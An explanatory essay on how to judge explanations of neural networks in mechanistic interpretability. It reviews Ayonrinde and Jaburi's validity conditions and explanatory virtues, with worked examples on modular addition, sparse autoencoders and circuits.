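# Explanatory virtues as criteria for judging explanations in mechanistic interpretability

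## What is an explanation of a neural network, and when is it valid?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal parts and steps by which a trained neural network computes its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes the procedures these networks follow. Engineers choose an architecture and a training method, but training sets the millions or billions of numerical weights that determine how a network plays Go, for example, or predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers can often produce a plausible explanation of how such a network works, but sometimes they produce several that contradict one another, and they have no agreed way to choose among them.

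A neural network is a function arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and the units that hold them are its neurons. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. Researchers therefore look for better units. Some train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and hope that each item stands for one concept. Researchers also look for circuits, parts of a network's computation that they claim carry out a particular task.

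Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual checks single out one explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found many circuits that reproduced the network's outputs without error. Even for one fixed circuit, they could assign logic gates to its neurons in several ways that all fitted the activations. They also took candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that tracked each algorithm's intermediate values when they altered those values. Two different algorithms got perfect scores. An explanation can therefore pass the field's own tests and still have incompatible alternatives, though the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in large networks, where nobody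 can list every candidate. Researchers have already published two incompatible explanations of networks trained on group multiplication.

Kola Ayonrinde, of the UK AI Security Institute, and Louis Jaburi, an independent researcher, addressed the problem in two May 2025 papers that draw on the philosophy of science. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines what an explanation of a network is and sets conditions for a valid one. It was published in October 2025 in the proceedings of AIES, the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, discusses which of two valid explanations a researcher should prefer.

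### The four conditions

A valid explanation, on their definition, is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. It must meet all four conditions.

*Model-level* means that the explanation concerns the network and leaves out the software around it. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. A chatbot is a larger system that picks a word or fragment from those probabilities, feeds it back into the model, adds instructions, and may call a search engine. Suppose a chatbot gives the right population for Lisbon because its software looked the figure up. That explanation may be true, but it is not model-level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this condition comes more from the field's history of studying single networks than from logic, and that researchers could look for mechanisms in whole systems. The condition is also limiting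 because people use whole systems, and when several models work together, a complete account of each one may explain little of their joint behaviour.

An *ontic* explanation refers to real things, in this case real parts of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's everyday example of a non-ontic explanation is that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. Each step leads to the next, but the aether does not exist. Their example from machine learning is less clear-cut. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, is about grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite abruptly, starts getting new ones right. Varma and colleagues propose that the circuit that generalises is more efficient than the one that memorises, because it produces equally strong outputs with smaller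 weights, and that training favours small weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class this explanation as non-ontic because it rests on a hypothesised efficiency measure. One could reply that weights and outputs are as real as anything in a network, so a ratio of the two also refers to something real.

So the condition needs a test for what counts as real, and they take one from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents some property of the input if it carries information about the property, if removing that information makes the network perform worse, and if swapping in activations from another input can make the network respond as if the property were different. Many published claims establish only the first of these. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes an example from BERT, an early language model. A probe (a small classifier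 trained on activations) could read off each word's part of speech, but when experimenters erased the information the probe relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, so it had barely been using that information.

*Causal-mechanistic* explanations give an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. "Heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, so they sit further apart on average, so the rod gets longer" is one, while "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" only cites a law. Correlations and statements of purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", also fail this condition. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes a case where the missing steps matter. CLIP, an image model, classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights influential pixels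 would correctly point to the label but wouldn't explain why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text. This is only one link in the chain, but it was enough to make the network's behaviour with other labels easy to predict.

A *falsifiable* explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" is not falsifiable, because it is compatible with any weather. For a network, the useful predictions are usually about interventions, such as predicting that deleting a particular part will remove a particular ability.

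The definition excludes much current research. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading this "chain of thought" is a popular way to find out what a model is doing. Explanations drawn from it fail the model-level condition, and the written reasoning does not reliably match the process that produced the answer. Methods that only check which human concepts the activations encode fail the causal-mechanistic condition, though Barez and colleagues count such work as mechanistic once researchers add interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect some of the excluded work to be useful in practice or as raw material for mechanistic work, and ask only that people not call it mechanistic interpretability.

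### The explanation inside the network

The ontic condition assumes that a network contains something real for an explanation to describe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption, which they call the explanatory view. On this view, the reason for a prediction lies in the internal steps that produced it, and a researcher can extract that reason. The older view treats a network as an oracle whose predictions people may trust only on its track record.

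Their argument is based on compression. An explanation answers a "why" question, and a good one lets somebody reproduce many observations from a short description. For example, one equation and a starting point can reproduce a long table of an ideal pendulum's positions over an hour. Shortness isn't enough by itself, since a zip file is shorter than the original but explains nothing. A network that gets new examples right must have learned some regularity like the pendulum's in training, and that regularity must be somewhere in its weights and activations. They call the idealised account of a network's behaviour in terms of its own learned structures the *ur-explanation*. Some ur-explanations will be uninteresting, since a network may have memorised its answers or may rely on a collection of faulty shortcuts. They also argue that each network has only one ur-explanation, but the XOR results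 make that hard to assume.

When the target is an ur-explanation, an explanation can be right or wrong about the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. *Behavioural faithfulness* is agreement between the outputs an explanation predicts and the network's outputs. *Explanatory faithfulness* also requires agreement between their internal steps. Let E be an explanation, M a network and D a distribution of inputs. Let s_i be the intermediate values that E gives for layer i, and x_i the activations of M at that layer. E is explanatorily faithful to M over D to the extent that s_i closely matches x_i at every layer.

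A network that adds two numbers modulo 113 shows the difference. Modulo 113, the count goes back to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and one explanation of a network that gets them all right is that it contains a lookup table with 12,769 entries. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the sums and found that it does something quite different:

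1. It turns each input into angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine.
2. It combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. The return to 0 after 112 takes no extra work, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through a whole number of circles.
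3. For every candidate answer c it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 for the right answer and less for all others.
4. It adds up these values over five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the candidate with the highest total wins.

The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. With k = 14 alone, the right answer, 37, scores 1, and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. Summing all five frequencies with equal weight gives 37 a score of 5 and 45 a score of about 1.4.

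The table and the trigonometric algorithm agree on all 12,769 outputs, so they are equally faithful in the behavioural sense. They differ only in what they predict about the network's internals. Nanda and colleagues found activations that rise and fall periodically with the inputs, and directions among the activations that match the sine and cosine of the summed angle, with more than 90% of the variance accounted for. The network's performance dropped to chance when they deleted the five key frequencies, and improved slightly when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies. The lookup table gives no reason to expect either result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this work as an example of an explanatorily faithful explanation and say that some other explanations in the field match their networks less well, layer by layer.

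Earlier in its training, the same network was much closer to a table. It answered its training sums perfectly but did badly on the rest until around the 10,000th pass through the data. The memorising network and the finished one behave alike on the training sums, so the definition has to specify a distribution of inputs. The task doesn't determine the algorithm either, since other networks trained on modular addition learn a different method, nicknamed "pizza", and some run more than one method in parallel, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024).

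The definition relies on layers, which need not match the real units of computation. One of its inventors, Ayonrinde, co-wrote a later paper that makes this point, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026). A designer can often spread one calculation over several layers or flatten several layers into one, and researchers have found circuits that run across layers. Under the paper's alternative, an explanation must be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it describes, wherever the component lies.

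### What the interpreter brings

How precise an explanation must be depends on who wants it and why. Someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can use a rougher explanation than someone who must guarantee the model's safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and they add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. In the modular addition network, the five cosine waves account for 95% of the variance in the output scores. Whether an explanation can treat the remaining 5% as noise or must account for it depends on what the explanation is for.

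The interpreter's prior assumptions also matter, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi use SAEs to show how these can go unnoticed. Anyone who uses an SAE to extract concepts from activations has already assumed that a network's concepts correspond to directions that simply add together, and that only a few are active at a time, even though the method appears to be free of theory. Using some popular variants also means assuming that a concept is rarely both weakly active and important. Researchers cannot avoid such assumptions entirely, because no method can separate mixed concepts in general without some assumption about how they are structured.

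A wrong assumption can hide a network's structure, as research on multiplication modulo 113 shows. Earlier researchers analysed networks trained on this task using the same frequencies that worked for addition. They found all the frequencies in use at once and took the algorithm to be a messier one. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent messiness to the choice of frequencies. Every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. With frequencies suited to the exponents, the activations become sparse, and the network turns out to reduce multiplication to addition. In this case at least, the interpreter's theory determined what people could see in the network but not what the network was doing, so dependence on theory need not count against the ontic condition.

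A larger assumption is that people can understand enough of what a network computes. A network may compute with concepts that no human has. People could learn some of these with effort and a good explanation; Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* for those that would stay incomprehensible whatever the help. If a network's behaviour depends heavily on alien concepts, mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed on it. *Explanatory optimism* is the conjecture that networks do not depend heavily on such concepts. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable class, given enough time and good tools; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. The "suitable class" has not yet been defined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no arguments for the conjecture, and they think a convincing case against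 even the weak form should make researchers in the field reconsider what they work on.

The modular addition network is mildly encouraging, since it learned to use trigonometry without being taught, and people who know some trigonometry can follow what it does. But it is tiny, and people already understood its task. There is little evidence from larger models. Barez and colleagues define a concept so that it need not have a natural human description, and report that researchers have barely explored the concepts that lack one. Gauderis and colleagues still list weak explanatory optimism as a conjecture, and none of their formal results assume it. They suggest that where it fails, attempts to restructure a network into simpler parts will fail too. Such failures would be some evidence against it, though attempts can also fail because people searched badly.

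## What makes one valid explanation better than another?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use *explanatory virtues* to choose between valid explanations that contradict each other. These are properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They collect about a dozen from the philosophy of science and give most of them a formula, so that different researchers will score an explanation the same way. Some of the formulas measure something different from what the verbal definitions describe.

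### The Bayesian virtues

In the Bayesian tradition, an explanation assigns probabilities to possible observations, and people should believe it more if it gave a high probability to what they in fact observed. Write E for the explanation, x for the observations x_1, …, x_n, and B for background knowledge. *Accuracy*, P(x|E), is the probability that the explanation gives to the data researchers fitted it to. The *prior*, P(E|B), is how probable the explanation was before anyone looked at those data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

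log P(E|x) = log P(x|E) + log P(E|B) + constant

The constant is the same for every explanation, so it doesn't affect comparisons. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and halving a probability adds one bit.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that many of the qualities people value in an explanation are parts of this one sum. They split log accuracy into two parts. *Descriptiveness*, Σ log P(x_i|E), measures how well the explanation predicts each observation on its own. *Co-explanation* is the remainder, log P(x|E) − Σ log P(x_i|E), and it is positive when the explanation makes the observed facts predictable from one another. For example, the Phillips curve, an inverse relation between unemployment and inflation, let economists use one figure to predict the other.

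Each of these quantities has a counterpart that can be calculated before seeing data, by averaging over the outcomes the explanation predicts. *Precision* is expected log accuracy, *power* is expected descriptiveness, and *unification* is expected co-explanation, so precision equals power plus unification. "Dropped objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "dropped objects fall" because it rules out more outcomes.

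Suppose a researcher tests whether a language model can close brackets and whether it can close quotation marks, and finds that it can do both. Explanation A posits one shared mechanism, so the model has both abilities or neither, with probability 0.5 each. Explanation C posits two independent mechanisms, each present with probability 0.8. In bits, they score as follows:

| | A: shared mechanism | C: independent mechanisms |
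| --- | --- | --- |
| Log accuracy | −1 | −0.64 |
| Descriptiveness | −2 | −0.64 |
| Co-explanation | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | −1 | −1.44 |
| Power | −2 | −1.44 |
| Unification | 1 | 0 |

C is more accurate, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 is more than 0.5. A is more precise and riskier, since a model with only one of the abilities would refute it outright. A's log accuracy (−2 + 1 = −1) already includes its one bit of co-explanation. Adding that bit again as a separate merit would raise A to 0 and lead to the wrong conclusion that A accounts for the data better than C.

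Wojtowicz and DeDeo attribute much bad reasoning to giving explanatory virtues the wrong weights. A conspiracy theory scores high on co-explanation because it links every odd fact to one hidden plot, but the plot has to keep growing to account for contrary evidence and the success of the cover-up. They also doubt that power and unification are always merits. A powerful explanation makes definite predictions, which are easier to test, but the world may not be that predictable. People also don't always want unification. In one experiment, people were asked why Lois painted her nails in the shower. They tended to prefer the explanation that she was worried about her antique bathroom rug over the explanation that she was obsessive-compulsive, although the diagnosis would connect the nail-painting with many other habits.

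### Where the formulas go wrong

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe precision as Wojtowicz and DeDeo do, as an expectation "conditional on the explanation being true". Their formula, however, averages over observations drawn from 𝒳, which they define as the set of possible observations, without giving probabilities for its members. The choice of probabilities matters:

- Averaging over each explanation's own predictions makes A more precise than C, as in the table.
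- If 𝒳 stands for the real data, and real models always have both abilities, precision is just log accuracy again and C comes out ahead.
- If all four combinations of abilities count equally, the best possible score is −2, and it goes to the vaguest explanation, which gives each combination a probability of one quarter. C scores −2.64 and A scores minus infinity.

Only the first version rewards risky predictions and needs no data, so it is the one to keep, for power and unification as well.

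A different problem with co-explanation, which Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out, is that it depends on which quantities people use to describe the data. Suppose the researcher records whether the model can close brackets and whether its two abilities match, instead of recording each ability. The facts and the explanations' accuracy stay the same, but A now predicts the two entries separately, with probability 0.5 for brackets and 1 for a match. Its co-explanation therefore drops from 1 bit to 0, while C's rises from 0 to 0.23 bits. This is awkward for interpretability, where researchers still disagree about whether to describe a network in terms of neurons, dictionary items or something else.

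Co-explanation does not distinguish between exact explanations. The trigonometric account of the modular addition network gives every correct answer a probability of 1, so its log accuracy and descriptiveness are both 0, which makes its co-explanation 0 too. The lookup table gets the same scores. By the formula, neither unifies anything, though the trigonometric account covers all 12,769 sums with one method and the table lists them one by one. When an explanation makes every observation certain, one observation cannot help predict another. The unity that interpretability researchers look for, one mechanism doing many jobs, must therefore be measured another way, most obviously by the length of the explanation.

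### Consistency, fruitfulness and simplicity

A second group of virtues comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. His *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as the standard criteria for judging theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat scope as unification. *Consistency* means that the explanation does not entail a contradiction (E ⊭ ⊥). For example, "Alice forgot the meeting and deliberately skipped it" is inconsistent. Unifying two theories can create an inconsistency that neither had alone, as happens when physicists try to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity.

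*Fruitfulness* is P(x_I|E), the probability that the explanation assigns to data x_I that were unavailable when somebody came up with it. In machine learning terms, accuracy is like a score on the training data and fruitfulness is like a score on a test set. The standard example is the eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington measured starlight bending near the sun by the amount Einstein's theory had predicted. If astronomers had measured the bending before Einstein proposed his theory, the same number would have counted towards accuracy. Kuhn's notion of fruitfulness was broader and included revealing "previously unnoted relationships" among known phenomena, which the formula leaves out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count practical usefulness as a form of fruitfulness, and it isn't obvious how a probability of new data would capture that either.

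*Simplicity* comes in three forms, and the lookup table for addition modulo 113 shows how far apart they can be.

- *Parsimony* is the number of entities that the explanation posits. The table could count as one entity or as 12,769, and the definition doesn't settle which.
- *Conciseness* is description length, |E|_B, the number of bits needed to state the explanation to someone who already knows B. Each entry takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the table takes about 87,000. The trigonometric algorithm fits in a paragraph, at least for a reader who knows trigonometry.
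- *Complexity*, k(E), is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. One line of code can print the whole table, by adding each pair of numbers and taking the remainder. On this measure the table may well be simpler than the trigonometric algorithm, which has to specify five frequencies.

If explanations are judged by their complexity, the trigonometric account's only advantage is its accuracy about the network's activations. Complexity also cannot be computed in general, so researchers can only estimate it.

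Judging simplicity by eye is also unreliable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, with its many epicycles (small circles that move along larger ones), with a "Copernican" system in which the planets move in ellipses around the sun. But the ellipses were Kepler's, and Copernicus's own system used circles and epicycles.

An explanation can also be too compressed to use if a reader has to unpack all of it to check any part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore suggest *local decodability* as a possible further virtue. An explanation is locally decodable when people can consult one part of it without working through the rest.

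In the Bayesian sum, simplicity belongs in the prior. If each extra bit of complexity halves the prior, log P(E|B) becomes −k(E), and an explanation's score is its log accuracy minus its complexity. Suppose A takes 10 bits to state and C, with its two mechanisms, takes 12. Then A scores −1 − 10 = −11 and C scores −0.64 − 12 = −12.64, so A ranks higher despite being less accurate. A's lead depends on the shortage of data. If the researcher tests other models independently and each has both abilities, C gains about 0.36 bits on A with every model, while the complexity penalty applies only once, so C overtakes A at the sixth model.

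### Hardness to vary

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, which the framework already requires of any valid explanation. The physicist David Deutsch argues that this isn't enough, using the seasons as an example. In the Greek myth, the goddess Demeter makes the world cold each year while her daughter Persephone visits Hades. The myth is falsifiable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and it is false because Australia has its summer during the Athenian winter. But its details are arbitrary, since a different goddess with a different grievance would give the same predictions. The real explanation is that the Earth's axis tilts, so sunlight falls more directly on one hemisphere than on the other. This correctly predicts opposite seasons north and south, and every part of the explanation is needed. Deutsch calls such explanations *hard to vary*.

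Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is accuracy. "Local" means that no explanation within a few edits of E scores higher, an edit being the insertion, deletion, replacement or swapping of symbols.

The score trades off accuracy against complexity as before, so it adds nothing to the comparison of A with C. The new part is "local", which means that an explanation is compared with its own near variants instead of its rivals. This is useful for finding superfluous parts, but it is a poor way to choose between two quite different explanations, since a bad explanation can still score better than all its near variants, and the best explanation anyone has can fail because of one unnecessary clause.

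The definition also doesn't quite capture Deutsch's idea, because it penalises unnecessary details but not interchangeable ones. Deleting Demeter from the myth improves the score by making the myth shorter without changing its predictions, but replacing her with another goddess leaves the score unchanged. Requiring every edit to worsen the score would be too strict, since even the tilted-axis explanation would fail if a word could be swapped for a synonym.

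A and C also fail the test, but this has little to do with their quality. Because the researcher has seen one model with both abilities, changing C's 0.8 to 0.9 raises its accuracy from 0.64 to 0.81 without adding length, and changing A's 0.5 to 0.9 helps A even more. The formula rewards this kind of overfitting because it only uses accuracy on the old data. In their text, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a modified explanation should do worse on new data. Replacing accuracy with fruitfulness would make the formula match this requirement, but researchers could then calculate the score only after new data arrived.

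They also give a measure of ad hocness, taken from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. Suppose a believer rescues the myth by adding a hypothesis H, that a second goddess warms Australia whenever Demeter grieves. The ad hocness of H is P(H) − P(H|E,B), the amount by which the original explanation E and background knowledge B lower its probability. This measures how well H fits the rest of the explanation, which accuracy and length don't. But it seems too lenient. If the myth gives no reason either to expect a second goddess or to doubt her, the measure is 0, and H doesn't count as ad hoc.

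### Appeal to laws

The last virtue goes back to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who in 1948 described a scientific explanation as a sound deductive argument with at least one general law among its premises. A law has to be true of everything it covers, and not by accident. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, while "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" would be true only by accident. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *nomological* if it appeals to general laws or universal principles about neural networks, and they give no formula. Citing a law is not enough to meet the causal-mechanistic condition, so the law has to support a mechanism, for instance by explaining why networks of some type develop that mechanism.

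Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) collect some candidates for such laws in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a physics-like theory of how networks learn is taking shape and that it should explain these regularities. The best known are scaling laws, which describe how a network's error on new data falls as a power of its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used. No one can yet reliably predict the exponents from first principles.

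Another regularity concerns the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. When every step uses the full dataset, the sharpness of the error surface (its curvature in the most curved direction) rises and then levels off near 2/η. Theorists can explain why it levels off. In a valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. Once λ exceeds 2/η, the network overshoots by more each time, and the growing swings push it towards flatter regions of the error surface. It is still unclear why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

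These laws describe aggregate quantities and don't determine which algorithm a network will learn. A researcher couldn't use them to predict whether a network that adds will learn the trigonometric method or the "pizza" method. A regularity called neural collapse comes closer to what mechanistic explanations need. Late in the training of a classification network, the activations in its final hidden layer cluster tightly around one average per class, and these averages are equally far from one another. A researcher could shorten an explanation by citing this regularity to account for the layout of the whole layer at once.

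Simon and colleagues still call mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science". They compare it to biology and their own field to physics, and they hope that theory will establish when the working assumptions of mechanistic interpretability hold, such as the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. For now, few explanations of networks can be based on laws, so researchers can seldom use this virtue to choose between two of them.

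### A test case: the full trace

Every network has at least one valid explanation for each of its outputs, because anyone with the weights can write down every multiplication and addition the network performs between the input and the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the *straightforward explanation*. It amounts to a formal proof that the network f gives the output y for the input x. It meets all four conditions for validity and is consistent and perfectly accurate, but it is nearly useless to a human reader. Wojtowicz and DeDeo similarly remark that the contents of an opened black box may be so unlike a good explanation that they scarcely count as one.

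Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the trace to argue that the virtues are not equally important. They rank simplicity, fruitfulness and hardness to vary highest, and they judge that the trace has none of them. It also lacks unification and appeals to no laws. Their judgment on simplicity is hard to dispute, since the trace doesn't compress the network at all. They consider the trace easy to vary because small changes to single weights usually make little difference to performance. The formula gives the same result, because rounding the weights to fewer digits would shorten the trace and leave the answers almost unchanged.

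It is less clear that the straightforward explanation lacks fruitfulness. A trace for one input can't be used to predict the model's output on other inputs. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe the straightforward explanation as a complete representation of the model, which someone could run on any new input to predict the model's output with certainty. By the formula, that makes it perfectly fruitful. The main reason to reject it is then its lack of simplicity, and hardness to vary, as they define it, already includes simplicity.

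They don't turn the ranking into a rule for combining the virtues, and they let researchers with different goals weigh the virtues differently. A general rule may be hard to find. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses an argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha, who applied Arrow's impossibility theorem, originally a result about voting, to the choice between scientific theories. Okasha concluded that no rule meeting certain reasonable conditions can merge the separate virtues' rankings into one overall ranking. The theorem applies when rankings are the only information available. It doesn't apply to accuracy and description length, because both can be expressed in bits and added up, but there is no agreed way to express an appeal to laws in bits.

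## How do sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs measure up?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues to compare four methods: clustering, SAEs, circuits and compact proofs. A compact proof establishes a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and uses an explanation to do so more cheaply than trying every input. For each virtue, a method gets one of three marks, depending on how far it rewards explanations that have the virtue. These are some of the standards in their rubric:

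| Virtue | Top mark | Middle mark | Lowest mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal-mechanistic | Explains the network end to end | Explains a part that could go into a full explanation | Has no use in a full explanation |
| Simplicity | Measures description length or complexity | Uses a weaker measure, such as a count of entities | Neglects simplicity |
| Consistency | Requires repeated runs to agree | Can give inconsistent explanations by chance | Places no weight on consistency |
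| Fruitfulness | Tests predictions even on new data chosen to be hard | Tests predictions on new data of the same kind | Tests only the fit to current data |
| Hardness to vary | Checks that every part is essential | Makes a limited effort to avoid ad hoc explanations | Consistently yields explanations that are easy to tweak |

Circuits and compact proofs get the top mark for being causal-mechanistic, SAEs get the middle mark, and clustering gets the lowest. Compact proofs also get the top mark for being hard to vary, while SAEs and clustering get the middle one. No method does well on appeal to laws. Compact proofs get the middle mark there, and the other three methods get the lowest.

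These marks are the two authors' own judgments, and both had a stake in the outcome. Ayonrinde helped invent a variant of the SAE that shares a column with ordinary SAEs, and Jaburi co-wrote a paper on compact proofs. The comparison is also uneven, because compact proofs only test explanations that researchers found in some other way.

Clustering is the weak baseline, in which a researcher sorts inputs or activations into groups and predicts that the network will treat every member of a group like a typical member. These predictions are testable, and using fewer groups makes the explanation simpler. But clustering doesn't describe the steps from input to output, so it isn't a valid mechanistic explanation under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition.

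### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers mostly judge an SAE by two numbers. Reconstruction error is the gap between the original activations and the SAE's version of them. L0 is the average number of dictionary items in use at once, and lower is better. L0 measures a form of parsimony, but it doesn't account for the size of the dictionary. An SAE could reach an L0 of 1 by giving every pattern of activations its own item, but it would then be a lookup table.

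Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, replace L0 with description length and call the result an MDL-SAE, after the "minimal description length" principle. They imagine sending the activations to a friend who has the dictionary. For each active item, the message must give its strength, which takes B bits, and say which of the D items it is, which takes log₂ D bits. The whole message takes at most about

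L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits. A bigger dictionary can reduce L0, but it makes each item longer to name.

Their example is an SAE for GPT-2, an early language model. It has 25,000 items, of which 65 are active at a time. Identifying the active items and giving each one's strength in 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or word fragment). Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favors the SAE, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance in the activations.

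Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the extreme case of one dictionary item for every possible 128-token input, and report 13,993 bits. This appears to be a slip. Naming one item out of that many takes about 1,999 bits, and they seem to have multiplied this by 7 where their formula adds 7, which would give about 2,006. Even the corrected figure depends on counting every possible input. In a real dataset of a billion tokens, naming an item would take only 30 bits, so the lookup table would have a much shorter description than the SAE. The lookup table's real drawback is its dictionary, which would need a billion entries. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary's length because it becomes negligible as the dataset grows, but that isn't true of a dictionary that grows with the dataset.

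Description length does help with a problem called feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one item with many narrower ones. In one language model, an SAE learned dozens of items for the letter "P" in different contexts. Suppose two concepts, A and B, each occur in 10% of inputs. An SAE could have one item for each, or it could have three items, for A alone, B alone and both together. The bits in this table are the average number needed to say which items are active:

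| | L0, two items | L0, three items | Bits, two items | Bits, three items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B are independent | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| A and B occur together in 9% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Splitting always improves L0, but it shortens the description only when A and B occur together often enough to justify an extra item.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs learned items that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits could share. Because a short code can still be unreadable, the researchers also require that people can understand each item separately, so that the explanation of several items together is roughly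 the sum of their separate explanations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that description length solved three problems with SAEs: unwanted splitting, the choice of dictionary size, and the lack of a unique explanation. That claim seems too strong, because the evidence for it is a toy calculation and a test on handwritten digits. There is better evidence that the lack of a unique explanation is a problem. In *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, Ayonrinde (2024) showed that one SAE's dictionary can explain the same activations in several ways with the same L0 and reconstruction error, and gave an example from a published set of SAEs. Gauderis and colleagues also built their 2026 framework on minimum description length.

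SAEs get only the middle mark for hardness to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a finding by Dan Braun and colleagues that some dictionary items help to reconstruct the activations but have little effect on the network's output, which makes them free parameters. Such an item is superfluous in an explanation of the network's behaviour, but not in an explanation of the activations, which would be less accurate without it. Researchers also enlarge dictionaries, or allow more active items, without a clear reason. Description length gives some guidance on size, but it can't show which items the network relies on.

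Later evidence has been mostly unfavourable to SAEs. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find "canonical units", a basic set of concepts that any good analysis would find. Larger SAEs found features that smaller ones had missed, and many features could be broken down further. For example, one for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The same year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, on which even simple methods such as prompting did better than SAEs. This counts against SAEs' fruitfulness, if fruitfulness includes practical usefulness.

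### Circuits

A circuit explanation matches parts of a network to the variables of a simpler causal model. Researchers group the network's parts, assign each group to a variable, and check that interventions on the groups correspond to interventions on the variables.

The classic example is a circuit in GPT-2 small that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2023. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this prediction to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer the model away from the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

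They proposed three criteria for such a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(X) the strength of the preference for "Mary" over "John" when only the parts in X are working normally.

- *Faithfulness* means that F(C) is close to F(M). Their circuit reached 87% of the full model's score.
- *Completeness* means that the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same damage. For every set K of parts of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when the name movers fail. A circuit without them could be faithful, but it would break down when the model would not.
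- *Minimality* means that every part matters. For each part v, there should be some set K of other parts such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score substantially. The set K is needed because a backup head only makes a difference once the main heads are gone.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present completeness and minimality as ways to encourage simplicity, but completeness often makes a circuit less simple by adding backup parts. They acknowledge that a circuit can't always meet all three criteria.

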